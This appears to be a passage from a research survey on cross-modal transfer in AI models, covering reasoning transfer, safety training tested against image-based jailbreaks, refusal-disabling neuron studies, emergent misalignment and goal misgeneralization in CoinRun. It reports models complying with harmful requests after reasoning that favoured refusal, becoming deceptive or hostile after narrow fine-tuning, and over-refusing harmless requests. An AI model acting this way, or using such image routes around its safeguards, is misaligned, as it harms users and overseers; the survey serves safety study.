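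Others dispute how to measure convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. They corrected for this by randomly re-pairing the items and measuring how much similarity remained. After this correction, measures based on the whole arrangement of items mostly stopped showing convergence, but measures of overlap between neighborhoods still showed it. They conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other. Koepke and colleagues reply that an image's ten nearest neighbors out of about a thousand are not very close to it, so this result is also about coarse structure.

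You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the comparison mixed up two questions: whether a measure looks at near or distant items, and whether it asks which items are linked or how far apart they are. They connected all the items with the shortest possible set of links and counted how many of these links two models shared. This measure covers the whole collection, yet it still showed convergence after the correction. The agreement weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. If a link has length a in one model and b in the other, on a common scale, it counts as

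w = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ),

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. Suppose that one length is 10% greater than the other. With τ = 1, the link counts as 0.91, and with τ = 0.01, as about 0.00007. You and colleagues used both settings, as well as τ = 0.0001. The stricter tests thus reject models that differ by only a few percent, and failing them is compatible with a fairly similar arrangement.

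## Reasoning trained on text and tested on images and sound

Researchers can take a vision-language model, which already accepts pictures, and post-train it further on text alone to plan a solution, work through it in writing and check the result. They can then test whether it does the same with a picture. The model has already learned to handle pictures and, after this training, to reason carefully, so only the combination is new. Han and colleagues' models were trained on images after the reasoning text and could have learned the connection at that stage, whereas here the text training comes last.

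The main rival explanation is also different here, with guessing a greater concern than memorized answers, because a model may get better at answering the question without using the picture.

### Two stages of training without images

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-REASONER*, started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. It first learned from 114,000 questions in mathematics, coding and science, with long worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Then it practiced on 57,000 mathematics questions by reinforcement learning. It answered each question eight times, and an answer earned a reward r of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. In the standard form of this method, each answer gets the score

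A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then favors the answers with positive scores, as in the SVG experiments. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong provides no training signal.

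| Text-only training | General questions in text | Questions with images (MMMU-Pro) | Medical images (NEJM Image Challenge) | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 38.3% | 41.8% | 122 |
| Worked examples | 50.4% | 40.4% | 45.0% | 946 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.3% | 40.6% | 44.4% | 232 |
| Both | 53.3% | 42.5% | 45.7% | 977 |

The full training added 5.7 points on text and about 4 on images. Reinforcement learning alone helped about as much as worked examples alone, even though it produced answers a quarter as long, so the gains did not come just from longer answers.

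The training strengthened something that the original model could already do with images. Asking the original model to reason before answering raised its MMMU-Pro score from 34.6% to 38.3%, a larger gain than the 2.1 points that the worked examples then added.

The subject of the training text also mattered. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score on mathematics questions with images from 24.7% to 28.1% and doubled the length of the answers. Training on medical questions raised that score only to 26.2% and did not change the length, but it helped slightly more with medical images than training on mathematics did.

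On three of four image benchmarks, the finished model, X-Reasoner, beat models of similar size that had trained on reasoning about images. On MMMU, for example, it scored 56.4% and the best rival scored 55.0%. The rivals did not all start from the same model, and one of them scored lower on MMMU than Qwen2.5-VL-7B had before any of this training. The comparison therefore shows that text-only training can compete with training on images, but not which is better for a given model.

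### Questions that do not need the picture

To check for guessing, Liu and colleagues hid the images and had both the original model and X-Reasoner answer every question three times. They removed the questions that either model got right every time, about a third of those in MMMU. On the remaining questions, X-Reasoner's lead over the original model on the four benchmarks fell from 3.4 to 6.2 points down to 2.1 to 3.2.

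Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation of true multimodal reasoning, but the filter misses partial guessing. If a model can narrow four options to two from the wording alone and then picks one at random, it will be right three times in a row only one time in eight. Most such questions therefore stay in the test, where better guessing can still raise the score.

Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) made a more direct check for sound in *Omni-R1* by comparing the gain with and without the extra input. They used reinforcement learning to train two models that accept audio, either on questions about real clips or on science questions in text. They tested the models on MMAU, a set of four-option questions about sounds, music and speech.

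| Model | Training | With the clip | Without the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 65.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Science text | 68.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Real clips | 68.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 52.7% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Science text | 60.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Real clips | 63.2% | 44.6% |

Text training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score by 2.3 points with the audio clip and 2.4 points without it, so the improvement probably had nothing to do with processing audio. Even training on real clips helped about as much when the models were tested without the sound as with it. These models also answered directly, without a chain of thought, so the gain did not come from reasoning in writing. Some of X-Reasoner's remaining lead could have a similar source.

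### The same problem as text and as a picture

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, built problems that no one can solve from the question alone. In one task, a grid contains two to six colored shapes, and the model has to give the position of the shape nearest to a target. For example, the text version might put a red square at (2, 3), a blue triangle at (5, 3) and a green rectangle at (3, 7). The distance between two cells is

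d = |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|,

which is 3 from the square to the triangle and 5 from the square to the rectangle, so the answer is (5, 3).

In the picture version, the model has to find each shape's row and column itself, on a grid of up to 10 by 10 cells. If it misplaces the nearest shape by one column, its answer is wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. Small visual errors matter less in the other task, which is to find the total area of several shapes, because the picture labels their dimensions.

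Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 text problems of each kind. After learning from worked examples, the smaller model solved 99.2% of the grid problems when they were presented as text and 4.8% when they were presented as pictures. The larger model's scores were 99.8% and 4.2%.

Reinforcement learning narrowed the smaller model's gap to about 76 points, but mostly because its text score was lower, at 82%, while its picture score was only 6.2%. The improvement was more genuine on the area task, where the larger model reached 28.0% on pictures, compared with 16% or 21% after worked examples (the paper gives both figures).

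The original models also failed nearly all the grid pictures, so they probably could not locate the shapes well enough for any reasoning to help. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller model on pictures with reinforcement learning, it reached 49.6%, or 64.4% if it was trained on the text version first. The text training had taught the model something useful for pictures, but the model could use this only once it had learned to read the grid.

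### Worked examples and rewards

The two training methods differed much more when Li and colleagues combined the tasks and asked for the total area of a target and its nearest neighbor. The models had trained on each task separately but never on the combination. In the picture rows, both training and testing used pictures.

| Combined task | Before training | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
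|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 3B model | 49.4% | 0.6% | 93.0% |
| Text, 7B model | 46.4% | 2.2% | 81.2% |
| Pictures, 3B model | 5.8% | 2.2% | 17.4% |
| Pictures, 7B model | 13.0% | 7.2% | 31.2% |

Training on worked examples almost eliminated an ability the models already had in text. This training rewards a model for reproducing each token of a given solution, and all these solutions followed one of two templates. A model can do well by learning the templates, but they don't help when a problem needs parts of both. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer and uses solutions the model wrote itself, so the model is less restricted in how it solves problems.

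X-Reasoner's worked examples did not cause this kind of damage. They covered a wide range of problems and included planning and self-correction, so the damage in the grid study probably came more from its narrow examples than from the method.

### Combining what a model sees and hears

The grid problems were hard to read but easy to reason about. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied nearly the opposite case in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*. Nine models that accept video and sound averaged 94.7% on questions about single facts in a clip. The researchers then wrote questions that combined two or three facts that all nine models had got right. Accuracy fell to 64.1% for two facts and 62.3% for three.

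Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was trained on multiple-choice questions about written scripts that describe videos. The table gives averages over nine reasoning scores and seven perception scores.

| Training | Reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.80 | 77.37 |
| Text: worked examples | 39.92 | 73.35 |
| Text: worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 49.39 | 76.41 |
| The same, then a short stage of reinforcement learning on real clips | 48.48 | 78.50 |
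| Real clips: worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 47.37 | 79.07 |

The worked examples hardly changed the reasoning score and lowered the perception score by four points. Reinforcement learning then raised the reasoning score by 9.5 points and reversed most of the drop in perception. The full text-only training used less than half as much computing time as the training on real clips. The short final stage raised perception above its original level and, by the researchers' preferred measure, kept 93.5% of the gain in reasoning.

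Half of the gain in reasoning came from two of the nine scores, and the main results do not include scores with the video and sound removed, so better guessing may again account for some of it. The choice of text also mattered a lot. After worked examples on general reasoning, reinforcement learning brought the average to 48.91 with the scripts and 44.64 with general and mathematics questions. The scripts came from real videos, but fictional scripts written by a language model that the researchers describe as text-only still raised the average to 47.50. Real footage was therefore not necessary, but training worked best when the text posed the same kind of problem as the test, such as keeping track of people and events from scene to scene.

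Better reasoning does not have to come at the expense of perception. Cheng and colleagues calculated the direction in which to change a smaller model's parameters to improve reasoning about clips (g_R) and the direction that would improve perception (g_P). They then removed the part that the two had in common:

g = g_R − (g_P · g_R / ‖g_P‖²) g_P.

A small step in this direction produced 81.7% of the usual improvement in reasoning and left perception almost unchanged. The ordinary step for reasoning slightly improved perception, so the loss of perception in the main experiment probably came from training without clips.

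Long reasoning may also make a model pay less attention to the image. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, a 2025 paper on vision-language models, found that attention to the image fell as the reasoning went on. Misread visual details caused over half of the errors the paper examined, and most of these errors disappeared when the model had to answer sooner. But *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that text-only worked examples improved perception in geometry, partly because the models rechecked their first readings.

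### A shortcut that pictures corrected

Text-only training can also teach a model a shortcut that ordinary tests do not reveal. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on prompts such as: there is a red circle and a green triangle; the circle is item A and the triangle is item B; which item is red? A model can solve this by content, matching "red" with the circle, or by position, choosing the first item because red was the first color.

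The model was perfect on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest in its training, but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer ones. The researchers continued its training with pictures in place of the lists, and later mixed the text version back in, never using more than eight shapes. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

To see which method each model used, they built pairs of prompts for which the two methods would give different answers, and copied activations from one prompt's run into the other's. The text-only model relied almost entirely on position. The model trained on pictures relied mainly on content, presumably because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture.

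Pictures also take up many more tokens than words, so the second model had practice with longer inputs. Adding filler tokens to the text training raised the text-only model's accuracy to 57.5%, an increase nearly two-thirds as large as the one from pictures. With both filler and pictures, accuracy was 83.6%. Pictures evidently helped in some further way, but text that disrupted token positions more thoroughly might do the same.

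Larger models show a similar pattern, though less clearly. On a comparable task in text, the vision-language versions of Qwen3 averaged 63.5% and the text-only versions 48.2%, but the two kinds of Qwen2 model scored almost the same. Developers may also have changed other things between versions. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison by training every model on the same amount of text. Adding image data improved spatial reasoning in text, especially in larger models, and left average scores on 16 text benchmarks about the same.

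### When a trained habit carries over

Reasoning trained on text helped with images and sound when the model could already extract the facts it needed from them, and when the training problems were varied or resembled the test problems. It hardly helped when the model could not extract those facts, or when the training had taught only a narrow template or a positional shortcut.

For reasoning to transfer, the model also has to use it when given the new kind of input. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models often write much shorter answers and skip the step-by-step work when a text problem is presented as an image. Training them on their own reasoning from the text version, paired with the image, closed the performance gap between the two formats. The size of this gap varies widely between models. On *VISTA-Bench* (2026), showing questions as images instead of text lowered GPT-5.2's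 score by 11.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's by only 1.6. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) found that a gap remained even after accounting for reading errors.

A model may also need to reason in writing during the test to benefit from training on written reasoning. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, trained versions of the Apertus model on the same text and image questions with and without written reasoning. Training with written reasoning improved results on images when the model could reason before answering, but lowered them by 2.2 points when it had to answer directly.

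Finally, the reasoning has to be about the picture or sound itself. The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) describes audio models that did worse the longer they reasoned. They had learned to reason from text, and might call a song sad because of its lyrics rather than its minor key. The developers repeatedly trained Step-Audio-R1 on its own answers, keeping only correct, coherent ones that mentioned features of the sound. It averaged 83.6% on five tests, compared with 68.3% for an earlier model, Step-Audio 2. But the largest gain, from 59.1% to 98.7%, was on spoken logic problems, which should be solvable from a transcript alone. On MMAU, which includes music and everyday sounds, the new model scored 77.7% and the earlier one 78.0%.

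## Safety training on text tested on images

In post-training, developers teach models to decline harmful requests, mostly using text examples. If a model also declines when an image conveys the harm, something closer to a value has transferred from text to images, not just a concept or a way of reasoning. In the earlier experiments, the prompt specified the goal. Here the prompt contains a request the model was trained to decline, so the response gives some evidence about what the model's behavior is directed toward.

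Refusal is imperfect evidence that a model holds a value, though. A model might refuse because the answer could hurt someone, or because certain words usually led to refusals in training. These reasons are hard to tell apart in text, but they should lead to different behavior when a photograph shows something dangerous that the text doesn't name.

### Counting successful attacks

An attack, in this research, is a prompt meant to get a harmful answer. The attack success rate is

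ASR = attacks that get a harmful answer / all attacks.

If 15 of 200 attacks work, the rate is 7.5%.

Researchers must decide which answers count as harmful. The simplest method searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. Another uses a safety classifier, such as Meta's LlamaGuard, to label each answer. Suppose that out of ten answers, four contain a stock refusal, three give harmful instructions and three are gibberish. Phrase matching would give an attack success rate of 60%, and a perfect classifier would give 30%.

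### Unlearning from text alone

The best-known evidence for transfer comes from unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain content. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, applied it to vision-language models using only text. Training reduced the loss

L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep.

L_harm is the ordinary prediction loss on harmful answers, and its minus sign means that training makes those answers less likely. L_refuse is the loss on a refusal to the same prompts. L_keep measures how far the model's predictions on harmless prompts have drifted from the original model's. Training updated only the language model, leaving the vision encoder and the layers connecting it to the language model frozen.

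The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5, as judged by LlamaGuard. The altered images came with harmless-looking text.

| Training | Text requests | Altered images | Mixed image-and-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning, one style of image attack | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Refusal examples, one style of image attack | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% |
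| Refusal examples, varied image attacks | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Text-only unlearning brought the rate below 8% on every test, and did so again for LLaVA-1.6. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that training with images adds no benefit and can take about six times as much computing. But the results in the last row are close to the text-only results, so the variety of the training examples mattered as well as their modality.

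Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, made a fairer comparison by writing text, image and combined versions of the same examples. Training on the text versions suppressed unsafe answers better than training on images alone, but training only on text could weaken the model's use of images. On a combined score for safety and usefulness, LLaVA-1.5 got 0.575 after text-only unlearning, 0.524 after unlearning from image-text pairs and 0.847 after unlearning from a mixture with selected examples converted. A mixture with randomly chosen examples converted scored 0.826, so mixing the two forms mattered much more than choosing which examples to convert.

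### From images back to text

In July 2026, Balaji, Ren and colleagues used the same loss to test transfer in both directions (*One Modality to Forget Them All*). They trained three older vision-language models of seven to nine billion parameters on harmful text and tested them on pictures of written requests. They also trained the models on image attacks and tested them on 72 text prompts covering the same 12 subjects. They then gave the text-trained models 90 new pictures of written requests in a much wider range of styles.

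Each cell gives the attack success rate after training, first by refusal phrases and then by LlamaGuard.

| Training and test | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, then pictures of words in one style | <5% / <0.5% | <5% / <0.5% | <5% / <0.5% |
| Images, then text | 40.3% / 13.9% | 3.1% / 2.8% | 31.9% / 9.7% |
| Text, then pictures of words in varied styles | 69.2% / 16.3% | 57.7% / 19.2% | 64.4% / 39.4% |

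Balaji and colleagues conclude that transfer is stronger from text to vision than from vision to text. The first two rows support this, but the third shows the opposite for every model on both measures. The text prompts also included academic questions and questions about legitimate industrial uses, which a model can sometimes answer without doing harm. The difference between directions may therefore come largely from the choice of test.

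It is also hard to say how badly transfer failed in the third row. Phrase matching overstates the failure because these models sometimes answered with gibberish. LlamaGuard understates it because, in a sample of answers labeled by three people, it missed about half of the unsafe ones and 74% of those that came after unlearning. The true rates are probably between the two measurements, which is enough to show that a model can keep much of the harmful behavior that text-only unlearning seemed to remove.

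Results from LLaVA may explain why the effect was shallow. Text training cut its harmful compliance with the single-style pictures from 86% to 1%, but its internal representations of harmful images hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1 between those before and after training. The training seems to have changed the model's answers more than its representations of the requests. Consistent with this, image training transferred to text only when it changed the language model. Changing only the vision encoder, or only the connection between the two, had no effect on responses to text prompts.

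All the pictures in the text-to-vision tests contained written words. The model could read the request and then treat it much like any other text, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the safety training carries over to photographs.

### A text-derived direction for refusal

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, looked for shared structure inside the models. They averaged a model's activations on harmful text prompts that it refused, did the same for harmless prompts that it answered, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a refusal direction d. They then strengthened whatever part of an image's activations h already pointed that way:

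h′ = h + α (h · d) d,

where α sets the strength.

In most layers, this made three models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, although the direction, d, came entirely from text. It also caused many wrong refusals. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of safe images. The activations for nearly any image pointed partly along d.

To correct for this, D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average activations for plain images in random colors. Suppose that h · d is 5.2 for a safe photograph, 6.1 for an unsafe one and 5.5 on average for the plain images (these values are made up). After the subtraction, the safe photograph scores −0.3 and the unsafe one 0.6, and the method pushes the model toward refusal only when the score is positive. With this and other refinements, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on video attacks rose by 59.4 percentage points. The text direction therefore did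 contain usable information about visual harm, but the presence of any image shifted the scores and obscured it.

A similar shift appears in ordinary use. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that merely attaching an image raised refusal of borderline requests by 23 to 51 points in some models. These refusals don't show whether the model noticed any harm in the picture.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, took the opposite approach and disabled refusal. In each of ten vision-language models, they found 48 to 130 neurons that helped cause refusal of harmful text, and fixed each neuron's activity at its average for safe prompts. This lowered refusal of directly harmful requests by 43 points on average. It also lowered refusal by 20 points on average when harmful images were paired with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity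 shown, so the models partly used the same mechanism for images.

A search for neurons specific to visual harm found at most nine per model, and disabling them had no consistent effect on new images. Li and colleagues conclude that visual safety is spread over many more dimensions than text safety. The models also refused more reliably when the harmful content was text shown in a picture. With the neutral request, they refused 10% to 93% of harmful images, depending on the model, and 62% to 100% of pictures of harmful text.

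### Did text training do nothing?

In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim against transfer. They trained vision-language models on neutral questions about 700 generated images of threatening scenes, such as dark laboratories with warning signs. The answers contained no refusals or safety advice. Even so, the average success rate across three sets of image attacks fell from 38.8–68.7%, depending on the model, to 14.2–23.8%.

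Copies trained on text-only safety data did worse than the image-trained ones for all four models. Yang and colleagues write that text-learned safety "stays inactive" when an attack arrives through an image, because text training leaves the visual pathway unchanged. But their image training also froze the vision encoder and changed only the language model, so an unchanged visual pathway can't explain the difference. The text-trained copies' worse results also don't show that text training had no effect. To isolate the effect of modality, the text-trained copies would have had to be trained on written descriptions of the same scenes, with the same neutral questions.

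### Harm that depends on the combination

Some requests are recognizably dangerous only when the text and image are considered together. A question about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item" sounds harmless until the image shows a firearm. No word in the prompt is likely to trigger a refusal, so these cases come closer to testing whether the model responds to harm rather than to particular words.

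*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) reports a pilot test in which Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm, but only 53.3% of the time when the image did. In a related comparison, the researchers kept the unsafe image and the intent the same and changed only how explicit the text was. Explicit wording moved the activations strongly toward refusal, while the rest of the activations' measured meaning stayed similar.

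The researchers then built a correction from the difference between the model's activations on harmful text, which it refused, and on risky combinations, which it answered. Adding a refined version of this difference lowered the share of unsafe answers on a separate test of combined harm from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model was not just refusing everything. The model evidently already had most of the ability to respond safely, but the combined inputs failed to activate it. However, the researchers also used 300 risky examples with images to build and refine the correction, so it was not learned from text alone.

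### Recognizing harm and acting on it

An unsafe answer can result from several failures. The model may overlook the firearm, identify it but miss the danger in the request, or recognize the danger and help anyway. Better vision would fix the first failure, and a better grasp of consequences would fix the second. Only the third clearly concerns what the model's behavior steers toward.

Xiao and colleagues inspected 200 unsafe answers by Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model seemed to ignore the risky part of the input. In the other 63%, it responded to that part without treating it as a risk. For example, it correctly identified a firearm and then gave general advice on changing its parts. The researchers describe these cases as a weak link between perceiving a risk and making a safe decision. But naming a firearm doesn't show whether the model connected the request with possible harm, so the 63%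 could include both answers where it missed that connection and answers where it made the connection but didn't act on it.

Written reasoning can help separate them. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, October 2026) compared two versions of a request with the same image and harmful question. One asked for an answer in words, and the other asked the model to mark a person, object or area with a box or point, which a robot or computer program could act on directly. These are average refusal rates for five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

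| Kind of request | Answer in words | Box or point |
|---|---|---|
| Directly harmful | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Based on social stereotypes | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physically dangerous | 43.8% | 12.7% |

One of the models, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype requests, its reasoning favored refusal 64.5% of the time, but it marked a target in over 99% of cases. In at least 63% of cases, then, it complied after writing reasoning that favored refusal. Written reasoning may not reflect everything that determines an answer, but in these cases the model had clearly detected the problem.

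Models may have failed to refuse because a format that requires coordinates gave them no way to do so. Shayegani and colleagues tested this by telling models that they could return dummy coordinates as a refusal. Claude's refusal rate on directly harmful marking requests rose from 74.1% to 88.3%, but VisionReasoner's stayed below 5%, so the format explains some of the failure in some models.

Training Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse directly harmful questions that called for answers in words did not make it more likely to refuse matching requests to draw boxes. Its refusal rate rose from 78.0% to 86.5% for the questions but fell from 9.7% to 1.8% for the box requests, possibly because the training also included ordinary box-drawing examples. Training it on refusals of box requests instead raised the rate to 94.2% for boxes and 95.6% for words. However, this version also refused 55.0% of harmless requests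 on a separate test, compared with 15.3% before training.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome.

| Study | Models | Safety training | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6 | Unlearning from text or image-text pairs | Text and image attacks | LlamaGuard and refusal phrases |
| Balaji and colleagues | Three models, 7–9 billion parameters | Unlearning from text or images | Pictures of words; text prompts | LlamaGuard, refusal phrases and people |
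| Yang and colleagues | Four models, 7–8 billion parameters | Neutral questions about threatening images, or text safety data | Image attacks | Compliance, judged by GPT-4o |
| Li and colleagues | Ten models, 2–32 billion parameters | The developers' own | Harmful text and images, separately and together | Refusal, judged by GPT-4o |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 | The developers' own | Harm visible only in combination | Safe or unsafe answers |
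| Shayegani and colleagues | Five models, two of them closed | The developers' own, then added refusals | Same question, different form of answer | Refusal, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the training method. Unlearning directly makes harmful text less likely, and a vision-language model answers in text whatever the input was. Ordinary refusal training links refusals to certain kinds of prompt, and an image can easily differ from those prompts. This would explain why text-only unlearning did well against image attacks in 2024, while models with only their developers' training often failed. It would also explain why refusals in words did not carry over to bounding boxes, since coordinates are not harmful text.

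How the harm is presented matters at least as much. Safety training transfers best when the model can read the harmful request in the image, less well when it has to recognize a harmful scene, and often poorly when the harm appears only from combining an innocent question with an image. Even readable requests lose some protection; *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that moving a whole harmful instruction from text into an image raised attack success by 11.6 points on average. An attached image can also make a model more cautious, but that effect appeared on borderline requests whose words were still in the text, so the two findings are compatible.

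These tests also mostly measure whether a model refuses. Teaching it the reasons for refusing, which the next section covers, may generalize differently.

### Bad behavior that spreads from a narrow task

Undesirable behavior can also spread beyond the narrow kind of example a model was trained on. In the experiment that introduced emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. According to *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026), those models then expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious life advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Unlike an attack, this behavior needs no special prompt, because the training has changed the model itself.

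Gulati and Raval tested cross-modal transfer with Gemma3-4B. They trained it on 1,500 pairs of face photographs and questions, with answers full of racial stereotypes. They then asked it 250 general questions about everyday photographs and 150 general questions in text. Because the harmful training data contained images, only the text questions test transfer to another modality.

A judge model scored each answer from 0 (aligned) to 100 (severely misaligned). The researchers took the worst score from the three answers to each question and averaged these across questions. The average severity was 70.7 for questions with images and 41.2 for questions in text. Before training, the model scored 1.4 on the questions with images.

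How far the behavior spread depended on how much of the model the training could change. Gulati and Raval trained small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank. The scores above are for rank 128, where the behavior carried over into text. At rank 8, the model scored 39.1 with images but only 1.2 in text. Every harmful example included an image, so with less capacity to change, the model may have learned to misbehave mainly when an image was present.

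They conclude that text-only safety tests can badly underestimate misalignment in vision-language models. The rank 8 result supports this, at least for models that learned the behavior from images. The size of the gap is less certain, because the two tests used different questions and photographs that include people may give a model more opportunities to stereotype them.

In another experiment, only 10% of the training examples were harmful and the rest were benign. The score on questions with images was again 39.1. The paper gives the same score and margin of error for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error. Further training on benign answers reduced the misalignment more than adjusting the activations did, but neither removed it completely.

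Emergent misalignment can also cross languages. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* reports that Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, showed misaligned behavior in all eight languages tested after training on harmful examples in English. The languages included English, Turkish, Hindi and Yoruba. The effect was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with a direction associated with misalignment.

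## Agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal

When a vision-language model helps with a request it should have refused, the answer alone rarely shows whether the model has the wrong goal. The cause is easier to identify in simple video games. If an agent dodges every enemy and jumps every gap but runs past the prize, it has kept its skill at the game and probably learned the wrong goal in training.

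*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) reports the first experiments that deliberately produced this failure. The paper contrasts it with a failure of capability, in which an agent in a new setting stops doing anything sensible. An incapable agent mostly causes accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about outcomes that nobody wanted.

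### A coin that was always on the right

CoinRun is a platform game. The character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It earns points only by touching a coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves.

Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. Their agent was a neural network that received the screen's pixels and had no memory of earlier frames. They trained it on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agent still got through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

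In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that only moved right, with or without jumping, got the coin in 55.50%, because many coins lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it missed the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

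The coin may have had a little influence, though. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the visible coin less often than they calculated an agent would miss an invisible one.

"Go right" is a guess about what the agent learned, since "go to the wall" would explain the same behavior. Further experiments favored "go right" for the part of the network that chooses moves, but the part that estimates future reward had learned to assign high value to the end of the level. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

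### Two goals that earn the same reward

The table shows what a skilled agent would do under each of two goals.

| Level | Goal: reach the coin | Goal: go right |
|---|---|---|
| Training: coin at the right-hand end | Goes to the end, 10 points | Goes to the end, 10 points |
| Test: coin directly on the route | Takes the coin, 10 points | Runs into the coin, 10 points |
| Test: coin on a ledge off the route | Climbs to the coin, 10 points | Passes below it, 0 points |

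Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to raise its average reward J over the training levels. If both policies survive equally well, then

J(reach the coin) = J(go right),

and the reward gives training no grounds for preferring one to the other. Only the last row separates them, and training contained no such levels. Which goal emerges then depends on what the network learns more easily, and moving right doesn't require recognizing a coin.

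The reward matched the designers' intent, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. The agent scored badly on the same reward it was trained on, whereas an agent with a badly chosen reward scores well by doing something unintended.

Now let a fraction ε of the training levels have a randomly placed coin, and let m be the share of those levels in which a "go right" policy misses it. For agents that always survive,

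J(reach the coin) − J(go right) = 10 ε m.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels (ε = 2%) greatly improved the agents' behavior, and more randomization helped further. Armstrong and colleagues' crude policy missed about 45% of randomly placed coins. At that miss rate (m = 0.45), the advantage of seeking the coin is 10 × 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.09 points per level, less than 1% of the reward. Over enough levels, this small advantage moved agents toward the coin.

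An agent can learn to pursue the coin without training on every coin position. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level went on to find coins anywhere in the level, including near the start and in the middle, where none had appeared in training.

A person can also supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues had a second agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. Their proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a person picked the correct one by comparing two pictures. After more training with the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. But unlike the standard agent,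 these agents also trained on levels with randomly placed coins, so part of the gain could come from the extra training.

### Corners, colors and keys

In a second game, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained more agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. This helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Varying the coin's position worked much faster, possibly because when the cheese is always near the corner, the routes to the cheese and to the corner differ only in the last few steps.

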